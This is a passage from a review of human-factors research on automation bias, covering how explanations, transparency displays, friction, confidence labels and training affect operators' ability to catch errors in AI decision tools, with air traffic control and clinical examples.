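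### Persuasive and checkable explanations

In the case of the unrecorded descent, the conflict-detection tool might explain its flag with "A and B are on crossing tracks at the same height and will pass too close." The controller would read much the same explanation whether the flag was right or out of date, so it gives her a reason to believe the flag but no way to test it. The tool could instead display "B: assigned height 35,000 feet, reported height 35,000 feet." She could then see immediately that the descent is missing from the tool's data and that B has not started descending.

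An explanation can help an operator notice an error only if three conditions hold. The explanation must be faithful, meaning that it gives the factors that actually produced the output. Checking it must take less effort than doing the task, or the operator might as well do the task. The operator must also know enough to recognise a bad reason.

These conditions fit the earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when p × d × L > c. Faithfulness and the operator's knowledge affect d, the chance that a check reveals an error, and a good layout reduces c, the value of the time a check takes. In the earlier example, a ten-second check of the better tool took time worth 1 unit but prevented an average loss of only 0.2 units. If an explanation shortens the check to one second, c falls to 0.1 units and the controller should check every pair. But if the explanation is so unfaithful or obscure that a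 glance reveals only one error in ten, the check prevents an average loss of 0.025 units, less than the 0.1 units of time it takes.

Faithfulness is hard to achieve. Heat maps, a common form of explanation, colour the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, warns that some of these maps are noisy and can change substantially after small changes to the image. Heat maps also show only where the important region is. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) points out that when a highlighted region contains both a suspicious feature and a surgical skin mark, the doctor cannot know which one the model used.

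### A visible fault that clinicians did not act on

The most direct test of whether explanations help operators notice a tool's errors used models that the researchers had deliberately biased. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's condition.

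The clinicians worked on two cases alone and on six with a model's predictions. Three of these predictions came from a standard model and three from a biased one. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The biased model's maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had considered the fault obvious and expected participants to notice it.

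| Model | Change in accuracy with the prediction alone | Change with the prediction and a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

(The changes are from the 73.0 per cent that clinicians achieved without AI.)

The heat maps recovered about two points of the loss, but chance could explain the difference. The plausible range runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps might have reversed well over half of the loss or none of it. Clinicians clearly did not reject the biased model immediately.

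The heat maps showed the fault and took only a moment to look at, so the participants probably lacked the knowledge to interpret them. A clinician has to know that colour over the bones means the model is not relying on the lungs, and that this is a reason to disregard its prediction. Medical training covers X-rays but seldom heat maps. The study was also an online survey with no real patient at risk, and its participants were fairly young, so experienced clinicians at work might do better.

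A tool can also explain its output with examples, much as clinicians learn from cases. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues used a model that estimates how far along a pregnancy is from an ultrasound image. It explains each estimate by showing parts of earlier images that resemble parts of the new one. Nine sonographers and one doctor each judged 65 images alone, then with the model's estimates, and finally with the explanations as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates and to 14.3 when the explanations were added, but the second fall was small enough to be chance.

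The researchers measured reliance by how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model gives 220 and she settles on 213, the weight she gives the model's estimate is 13 ÷ 20, or 0.65. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, a difference again within the range of chance. Reliance counted as appropriate when participants relied on the model where it was better than they were, or did not rely on it where it was worse. Reliance was appropriate for 65.8 per cent of estimates without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them, which is no clear improvement. Participants' confidence, however, rose slightly but significantly with explanations.

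Individual participants differed widely from these averages. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, although a sample of ten people is too small to detect any but the strongest predictors.

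The task was also unfamiliar, because sonographers normally measure a foetus rather than judge its age by eye. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying it. An explanation that made them generally more sceptical would have made their estimates worse, so a useful explanation has to make people doubt the wrong outputs in particular.

### Written reasons and readers who cannot judge them

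Language models can now give reasons in ordinary sentences that people can read without training. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations in a randomised trial of 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main hospital training. The students answered 25 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. A third of the students had no explanations, a third had correct ones, and a third had misleading ones that often started from true premises and drew a false conclusion.

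Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the trial, gives the main figures.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 3) | Share of wrong answers that matched the option the misleading text promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about the same amount. Students given misleading explanations were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they could no longer tell from their confidence when they might be wrong.

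The trial is weaker evidence about the benefits of explanations than about their harms. Guessing among five options would give 20 per cent correct, so the questions were far too hard for these students, and few of them could have checked the explanations. Correct explanations barely helped, which is puzzling given how strongly misleading ones steered students. The misleading explanations were also designed to be completely wrong, whereas a real tool's errors are usually mixed with sound reasoning.

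*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, which compared three kinds of explanation with a bare prediction among people with different levels of expertise. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, but the details here come from the 2025 preprint. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI classified ten of the 12 correctly. Participants saw its prediction alone or with a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation. A separate language model wrote the written explanations to fit the AI's predictions, so a wrong prediction also received a plausible justification.

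| What the public saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

None of the three kinds of explanation reduced the harm from wrong predictions, and the written ones made it significantly worse. When the AI was right, people trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations poor. A vague explanation contains little that a reader could find false, and Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

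Written explanations still gave the best average result, because the AI was usually right. If the AI is right in a share q of cases, the table implies an average change in accuracy of 13.4q − 21.1(1 − q) points with written explanations and 8.6q − 14.6(1 − q) with the prediction alone. Written explanations give the better average when q is above about 0.58. The AI improves on people working alone only when q is above about 0.61 with written explanations, or 0.63 without them. Assuming people would respond the same way to a more or less accurate tool, the most persuasive format was therefore the best on average whenever the tool improved people's accuracy.

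A buyer who looks only at average accuracy will choose that format, though it leaves people least able to catch the tool's errors. That may be acceptable if all mistakes are equally serious, but it is a poor choice if the errors cluster in rare, dangerous cases, as the conflict-detection tool's errors did in storms.

### How well do experts resist?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in each photograph, with up to three suggestions. Wrong predictions made almost no difference to their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author, Orson Xu, says that an expert can evaluate an explanation against existing knowledge, whereas for a less experienced user it "may become part of the evidence that convinces them."

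This account is plausible, but the experiment supports it less strongly than it seems to. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5 per cent of images. With accuracy that low, bad advice could not have lowered their scores much, even if they had followed all of it.

The study's measure of deference has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they never gave a correct final answer on an image that the AI got wrong. Each physician had only two or three such images. Someone who ignored the AI entirely and had an 11.5 per cent chance of naming each disease would miss both of two images with probability (1 − 0.115)², or about 78 per cent. They report that deferential people were less accurate to begin with, and that medical students deferred more than physicians. The definition alone could produce part of the first result, and perhaps part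 of the second.

Other evidence suggests that expertise gives partial protection. In the 2023 mammogram study, wrong suggestions harmed the most experienced radiologists much less than the least experienced, but planted errors still lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan. Expertise in the exact task seems to matter more than general training. Jabbour's participants were qualified clinicians but not specialists in reading X-rays or heat maps.

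Explanations may help experts judge when their own answers are reliable, which could help them decide when to ask a colleague. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). But their accuracy improved most with the prediction alone and least with written explanations, although that difference could be due to chance.

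The study also compared people who judged each image before seeing the AI's answer with people who saw the answer first. Among members of the public, seeing the answer first raised the share who were deferential by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians given written explanations, the share rose by 19 points. But final accuracy was about the same in either order once participants had received the same information. Xu and colleagues overstate their results in calling them clear evidence for judging first, especially as the order made little difference in Everett's trial with 70 clinicians. Still, an explanation probably does bias readers more if they have no view of their own to compare it with.

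### Cases where explanations helped

The best result for written explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, while the others had advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats.

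| Format of the advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (plausible range −1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

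Only the step-by-step format produced a clear gain. The list of five was slightly longer on average, so the amount of text does not explain the difference. Step-by-step reasoning connects each finding to the diagnosis, which gives a radiologist specific statements to compare with the scan.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step explanations help physicians find and correct the model's errors. The overall gain cannot establish this, because asking the model for explanations also changed its diagnoses. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly when it reasoned step by step, and 15 when it gave a diagnosis alone. That difference could account for up to five of the 7.2 percentage points that separated the two groups of radiologists. A better comparison would give everyone the same diagnoses and vary only the explanations.

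Skin image diagnosis allows a cleaner comparison, because the same doctors worked with and without explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on cancers and their accuracy on harmless moles) of 79.9 per cent with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7 per cent when explanations were added. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists became more accurate, 20 became less accurate and 22 did not change. The 2023 study of dermatologist-like explanations found that the explanations raised doctors' trust and confidence but not their accuracy. That study's explanations pointed to features that dermatologists already use for diagnosis, which makes them easier to judge than a plain heat map.

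Other gains from explanations are smaller or less relevant. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with an AI's predictions and to 88.5 per cent with heat maps, but the second rise was not significant. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a gain from explanations. Because the AI's advice was correct in every case, that study could show that explanations persuade people to accept good advice, but not whether they help people reject bad advice.

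### The effort of checking

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in total. It found that explanations can make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Very technical explanations and very simple ones can both increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. The review excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on explanations, so it may have missed relevant experiments.

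Spending more effort on verification did reduce complacency. Romeo and Conti also cite earlier work in which people trusted automation too much when its output was harder to verify. These findings are compatible because an operator is more likely to catch an error if she checks the output, and she is less likely to check if doing so is difficult. A good explanation therefore directs her effort to the one or two facts that decide the matter, rather than making her feel, as a persuasive explanation does, that no effort is needed.

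In Xu and colleagues' figures, similar images did more harm than the prediction alone when the AI was wrong. This does not support their suggestion that similar images might encourage the public to compare actively, while a written explanation invites passive acceptance. Perhaps people saw a few matching pictures of melanoma and took them as confirmation. The AI had chosen those pictures to match its own prediction, so they were not independent evidence, just as the missing identification reply was not independent evidence for the Patriot crew.

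### From still images to a moving process

These results apply only partly to operators who watch a changing process under time pressure. A photograph stays the same while someone studies it, and most participants had one task and no emergency. None of the experiments whose results are detailed above tested people who had to monitor a process, do other work and decide within seconds.

Explanations are less useful to such operators because they have less time to read them and other tasks to attend to. The step-by-step explanations in the radiology study averaged 189 words. At 240 words a minute, a controller would take 47 seconds to read one of that length, and aircraft A would fly more than six miles in that time. The explanation could also be out of date before the controller finished it. If clinicians with time to look failed to act on a fault in a heat map, an operator with several other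 tasks is unlikely to do better with the same kind of map.

Explanations accompany outputs, and the participants in these studies received a prediction for every case. When a conflict-detection tool misses a crossing, it displays nothing, so the controller has no explanation to inspect. Explanations may therefore help operators guard against wrong advice without reducing omission errors.

An operator has one advantage over someone reading a photograph, though, because the process soon supplies new evidence. If a tool classes a pair of aircraft as safe because aircraft B is descending, the next few height readings will show whether B is descending. An operator can check an explanation that includes such a prediction without understanding the model, provided she looks again while there is still time to act.

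The little evidence from outside image reading does not favour explanations. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study in which explanations of wrong predictions led clinicians to make worse choices of antidepressant, and annotations had little effect in the recent experiment with nurses. The image studies are good reason not to count on explanations as a safeguard in a control room, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a one-line display of B's assigned height would help a controller, because hardly any of them tested an explanation that short and easy to check.

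## Which changes to interfaces, procedures and training help?

A transparency display shows the tool's current actions, predicted outcomes and level of confidence, in addition to an explanation. Researchers have tested such displays more thoroughly than most other remedies, usually with people who direct unmanned vehicles.

### Showing what the tool is doing

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides the information an operator may need about a tool into three levels, loosely based on Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The table applies the paper's three levels to the conflict between aircraft A and B.

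| Level | What the display shows | What a conflict-detection tool might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool's current state, goal and proposed action | Conflict between A and B; turn A left |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it is working within | Both have an assigned height of 35,000 feet; a right turn would bring A close to another aircraft |
| 3 | What it expects, and how uncertain that is | Without a turn, they pass 2.8 miles apart, or 5.3 if B meets a headwind |

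Chen and colleagues think operators sometimes need only some of the levels. Someone in a hurry, for example, may manage with the proposed action and the expected result. They also do not expect transparency always to raise trust, since a display that reveals an unreliable tool should make people trust it less. They do expect it to increase workload, because operators would have more to read.

In an early experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, participants sent unmanned vehicles on missions while a program recommended plans. The program was wrong on three of every eight missions. Participants performed better as the display showed more levels of transparency, and their workload and response time did not increase.

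*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) shows where such gains come from. For each mission, 131 students chose between two vehicles. They weighed travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and allowed for conditions such as rain on the route. A tool recommended one vehicle and was wrong a quarter of the time. The transparent display added a chart of the tool's calculations. If those calculations left out rain on the route, the chart had no rain symbol.

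| Measure | Basic display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations that students accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations that students rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time taken for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, on a scale of 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

(These figures are for the 64 students who saw no confidence labels, which the same experiment also tested.)

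These rates imply that overall accuracy rose from 81.8 to 86.5 per cent, almost entirely because students accepted more good advice. They still followed more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, even though the mistake was visible on the screen. Explanations of medical images had a similar weakness.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the tool was less reliable but made no difference when it was more reliable. People probably looked less closely at the display when they expected the tool to be right. So transparency may help least with the reliable tools that a control centre would buy.

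A display that shows more information can be quicker to use than one that shows less. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students a similar task with three displays. Students with no extra information took 14.2 seconds to make a correct decision, and those who saw only the tool's final scores took 19.9 seconds. Those who also saw how the tool had calculated the scores took 15.7 seconds and reported a lower workload than the scores-only group. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the fuller display's advantage to its simple symbols.

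They also tested whether people do better with the information but no recommendation. Students chose the right vehicle 89 per cent of the time with recommendations and 85 per cent without. They were slightly better at spotting errors in the extra information when they had no recommendation (94 per cent against 93), but this did not improve their choices. Removing the recommendation therefore seems a poor remedy, at least for a tool that is right 82.5 per cent of the time.

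Most research on agent transparency has used students. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments, 12 of which used people with no expertise in the task. In the nine experiments that measured situation awareness, transparency either improved it or had no effect. Workload rose in only two experiments, although Chen and colleagues had expected transparency to increase it.

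In nuclear control-room experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, which the review includes, the effect of showing licensed operators what the automation was doing depended on where the information appeared. When the displays showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, operators noticed more deviations in the plant and reported a lower workload. Separate displays for an automated system that ran the whole plant had no clear benefit, and operators with them noticed fewer deviations and verified less. The extra displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

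Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues also tested transparency with ships' officers. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, they asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system. A related dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload, and recommends transparency for supervising autonomous ships.

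### Giving the operator the facts behind the decision

A designer can also leave the tool's workings hidden and show the operator the facts that the decision depends on. For aircraft A and B, the display would show heights, routes and wind so that the controller can assess the conflict herself. This also works for models whose calculations nobody can explain in plain words.

In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh ran an experiment with 90 people recruited online. Each participant commanded an imaginary spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe. Everyone saw six charts describing the proposed landing path. Some also saw the conditions behind it (satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry), and some of that group had to answer a question about each condition. Participants made an initial decision, saw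 the AI's advice, and then made a final decision.

| Stage | Without the conditions | With the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First decision, before the advice | Typically agreed with the AI 60 to 85% of the time | Typically agreed 80 to 95% of the time |
| Final decision, after the advice | Agreed about 90% of the time on average | Agreed about 90% of the time on average |

The AI was always right, so agreement with it also measures accuracy. People who knew the conditions made better decisions on their own, but everyone did about equally well after the advice. Srivastava and colleagues say that the information reduced over-reliance, because people who had it changed their minds less often. The experiment cannot show this, since changing one's mind to agree with the AI was always right.

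The earlier study does show that people who had the facts needed the AI less, which should protect them when the AI is wrong. A follow-up study, *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, varied the AI's reliability. It reports that the approach improved awareness and performance, reduced over-reliance, and left participants able to tell when to trust the advice. This evidence is more relevant, but it comes from the same line of research, and the study needs repeating with trained operators.

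The information took more effort to use, but people who had it felt less frustrated and thought they had performed better. Participants who had to mark each of the six charts as good, bad or uncertain found the task more demanding and more frustrating, and did not make significantly better decisions.

### Making the operator stop and think

Friction is a deliberate extra step between seeing a tool's output and acting on it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives an ethical argument for it. The paper distinguishes an operator who follows a tool without looking at the contrary evidence, which is a kind of negligence, from one who has seen that evidence and follows the tool anyway.

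Suppose a doctor notices signs of sepsis in a patient but sends her home because the tool gives her a low risk score. If her family asks why, he can only say that the tool is usually right. That is a reason to trust the tool, but it does not address the signs he saw. Hospitals keep a doctor in the decision to weigh such signs, so deferring like this defeats the purpose of having him there. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the resulting error is morally worse than the same error by a fully autonomous system.

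That last step seems too strong. If the tool is right in 99 of 100 similar cases and the doctor in 90, following the tool may give the patient her best chance. Jovchevski and colleagues accept, when they discuss autonomy, that a person can reasonably think one output is wrong and still consider the tool more reliable than himself. Their objection is stronger against someone who keeps deferring as the tool's errors accumulate. The argument supports making operators weigh the evidence, but not having them overrule the tool more often.

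They propose two kinds of friction. A reflection machine shows the operator questions instead of answers, such as which other illness could explain a patient's readings. A defeater is a warning that gives the operator a reason to doubt the tool's output. The reason may be a problem with the data ("the temperature reading is six hours old") or evidence for a different conclusion ("her heart rate fell after pain relief"). A defeater can use only the data the tool has, so it could not have alerted the controller to a descent that nobody had typed in.

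The paper presents no experiment with either design, but Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested related ideas in 2021. In an online experiment with 199 people, an AI suggested how to change a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These participants followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who received the suggestion and an explanation immediately. They also tended to dislike the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so users may press an employer to remove such designs even when they are effective.

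Other evidence on deciding first is mixed. Whether people decided before or after seeing the tool's output made little difference to doctors' accuracy in Everett's trial or to final accuracy in the skin-image experiments. An operator who writes down a first opinion leaves a record that others can compare with the tool's output, but she will not necessarily catch more errors.

Procedures can prompt people to check automated advice without new software. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and others, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Seventy-five per cent of the pilots using it shut the engine down, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist. Skitka and colleagues later found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their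 overall performance or accuracy. Making them answer only for a different task, keeping a marker on target, did not help. An employer who praises controllers mainly for handling more traffic might therefore weaken their checking.

The habits a tool encourages may also matter more over months than in a single session. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more over time on tools that gave direct answers than on tools that supported deliberation. When the tool later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The source is a brief summary in an opinion article, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the laboratory results on complacency.

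Friction always takes time. If a controller receives 30 conflict flags an hour and a question adds 20 seconds to each, she spends ten minutes of every hour answering questions. The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen had 36 seconds between the first TCAS order and the collision, and a question about alternatives would have used much of that. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection machines do not suit decisions that people must make in seconds, and suggest using them where there is time, such as when planning a military mission.

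Too many warnings could also overload operators, who might then dismiss them, as nurses dismiss false alarms. Operators can also start answering required questions without thinking about them. Jovchevski and colleagues propose making the questions less predictable and adapting them to the answers, which might keep people engaged but would take even more attention. It seems better to reserve friction for the few decisions where an error would be serious and checking has a good chance of finding it.

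### Showing how reliable the tool is this time

A tool could help an operator choose those decisions by estimating how likely each output is to be right. For example, the conflict-detection tool that made most of its errors in storms could show the controller which pairs to check. The estimates must be accurate, so that about 90 per cent of the outputs marked "90 per cent" are right.

The 2024 experiment with unmanned vehicles also tested this. For 67 of the 131 students, the tool labelled each recommendation "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and the researchers explained what the labels meant.

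| Label | Recommendations that were right | Right ones that students accepted | Wrong ones that students rejected | Students' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 90% | 91% | 64% | 88% |
| Somewhat confident | 60% | 87% | 74% | 82% |

(The last column combines the others.)

Students took longer over recommendations labelled less confident and caught more of the wrong ones, but they also rejected more good advice. They did the reverse with recommendations labelled highly confident. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and students who saw the labels did no better overall than students who didn't.

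On the highly confident missions, students would have scored 90 per cent by accepting every recommendation, slightly more than they achieved by judging for themselves. Their own judgement was much more useful on the other missions, where accepting every recommendation would have scored 60 per cent. A label could therefore save time even if it does not raise accuracy, as long as the one recommendation in ten that is wrong does not lead to disaster.

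*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an earlier study, by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006), in which pilots benefited more. The pilots received advice about ice forming on the aircraft, and those who saw the system's changing confidence followed less wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. But low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so a pilot could do well by rejecting all of it, and some did. If the advice were right 60 per cent of the time, rejecting all of it would discard more good advice than bad.

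Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, describe a tool that estimates its own reliability from the situation. A program called Cognitive Shadow learns from experts' decisions how to assign threat levels in maritime surveillance. A second model learns when the first is likely to be right, and gives each assessment a score from 0 to 1. An organisation can let the program decide by itself when the score is above a set threshold, and leave the less certain cases to people.

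Schulze and colleagues have run the system in simulated surveillance of Canadian Arctic waters, with measures that include accuracy, missed cases, workload and awareness. They call the work ongoing and report no results on these measures, so it is not yet evidence that the score helps operators. The program also learns from people, so if "right" means matching the experts, it will give high scores to mistakes that the experts also make, and nobody would look for those mistakes above the threshold.

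### Practising with a tool that fails

A controller whose tool has worked for months has no recent experience of catching its errors, and training can provide that experience safely. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, the aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. The researchers then recorded which readings each person called up before accepting a diagnosis, and compared these with the readings needed to verify it.

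Comparing how much people check a diagnosis with how much checking it requires measures complacency more directly than counting missed failures. Participants who had experienced the failures in training checked significantly more, although participants in general still checked less than they needed to. Those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. But the study had so few participants that it provides much stronger evidence that the training increases checking than that it prevents wrong decisions.

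The main drawback is the simulator time required, and employers would probably have to repeat the training. After months of good performance by the tool, operators would again learn that checking rarely finds anything. The planted failures should also resemble the tool's real ones. A controller who has practised with missed crossings in storms learns when to check, which she could not learn from random failures. Too many failures could make her distrust a good tool, so trainers should also tell her how rare real failures are.

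### Practising without the tool

Operators can also do the work themselves at regular intervals. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this with the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 complacency experiment. After 40 minutes of automated engine monitoring, the researchers had some participants watch the gauges themselves for ten minutes, then switched the automation back on. These participants then noticed significantly more of the failures that the automation missed than people who had used it throughout.

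This is good evidence that a short period of manual work can restore monitoring within a session, although it does not show how long the benefit lasts. Preserving a skill over years is a different problem. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying held up fairly well even where they had practised little. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step and recognising instrument failures.

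Practice should therefore include the mental work that a tool normally replaces. A controller could work through recorded traffic without conflict alerts, predict which aircraft will come too close, and compare her predictions with what happened. Turning an aircraft by hand after the tool has found the conflict would not exercise that skill.

Recent evidence of skill loss, though still thin, makes such practice more urgent. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the main clinical example, doctors working without AI found fewer adenomas after the tool was introduced than before. In a review of medical research, Chiara Natali and colleagues (2025) add that AI may keep trainees from ever acquiring skills, a problem that before-and-after comparisons of experienced doctors would not reveal.

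A randomised experiment reported in January 2026 by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic supports that concern. In it, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant scored 50 per cent on average, and the others scored 67. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. The study covers one short lesson, so it shows weaker learning but provides little evidence about the decline of established skills.

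If a hospital switches off its colonoscopy AI for one patient in ten so that doctors can practise without it, they may miss growths in those patients that the tool would have marked. Practising on recorded examinations avoids this risk, but it only trains doctors to spot growths, and a colonoscopy also requires them to steer the camera and expose the bowel wall. No trial seems to have tested yet how much practice would prevent the decline that the Polish study found.

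### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency display | Rejecting good advice; losing track of what a tool is doing | Good for accepting right advice, mixed for awareness, weak for rejecting wrong advice | Usually no extra workload; a poor layout slows decisions |
| Facts behind the decision | Having no independent view of the situation | Promising, but from one line of research without trained operators | More effort, though less frustration |
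| Deciding before seeing the advice | Following wrong advice | Mixed | An extra step at each decision, which users may dislike |
| Questions and contrary evidence | Following a tool despite signs that it is wrong | Mostly argument | Time and attention; unsuitable when seconds matter |
| Holding people to account for accuracy | Missed problems and wrong advice followed | Some experimental support | Little money, but employers may have to accept slower work |
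| Reliability estimate for each output | Checking the wrong cases | Mixed: pilots benefited in one study, students did not in another | Little time to read; operators may reject correct advice |
| Training with planted failures | Checking too seldom | One small experiment that measured checking directly | Simulator time, probably at regular intervals |
| Regular work without the tool | Poor monitoring and fading skills | Good within a laboratory session, untested over years | Time, and the tool's benefits while it is off |

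## How should a tool be tested with its operators, and what do regulators require?

A display that helped students direct unmanned vehicles may not help nurses use a sepsis tool. An organisation therefore has to test its chosen tool with the people who will use it. The test can measure what operators know about the situation, what they decide, or both.

### Measuring what one operator knows

Researchers mostly use three methods to measure a person's situation awareness. In SAGAT (the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique), which Endsley devised, they freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments and question the operator while she cannot see the displays. In SPAM (the Situation Present Assessment Method), they ask one question at a time while the work continues and the displays stay visible, and they record how long she takes to answer and whether she is right. In SART (the Situation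 Awareness Rating Technique), operators rate their own awareness afterwards.

| Method | A question for the controller | What the answer reflects | What the method misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | With the screen blank: "What height is B at?" | What she has in mind at that moment | Whether she could have found a fact she doesn't remember |
| SPAM | With traffic moving: "Is A or B higher?" | How quickly she can recall or find a fact | Her busiest moments, if she puts the question off until she has time |
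| SART | After the session: "How well did you understand the situation?" | Her confidence, and how demanding the work felt | Anything she does not know she missed |

In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, people in a flight simulator answered 38 SAGAT questions on paper during six freezes. They had to turn to the right to write, so they could not see the flight displays. The freezes came at fixed points, after each part of the flight examination. Random timing is safer, because someone who expects a freeze can memorise the readings just before it.

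In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies, and suggest SAGAT as current best practice. SAGAT detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, compared with 64 per cent for SPAM. Both figures may be too high, because studies that find no difference are less likely to be published. Endsley also wrote much of the meta-analysis behind these figures, so an independent count would be useful.

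One objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory. A controller who has forgotten B's height but can find it in a second has not lost track of B. Moens and colleagues report a meta-analysis that found no relation between SAGAT scores and working memory, which weakens the objection but does not refute it. Reviewers also disagree about whether the freezes disrupt the work. In one review, none of 11 studies found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload, while 6 of 15 studies found such an effect for SPAM.

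Self-ratings of awareness are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task, but in most studies they did not correlate with how accurately people answered factual questions. They vary with confidence and workload instead. The outcome can also bias them. Someone whose session went well by luck may rate her awareness highly even if she knew little.

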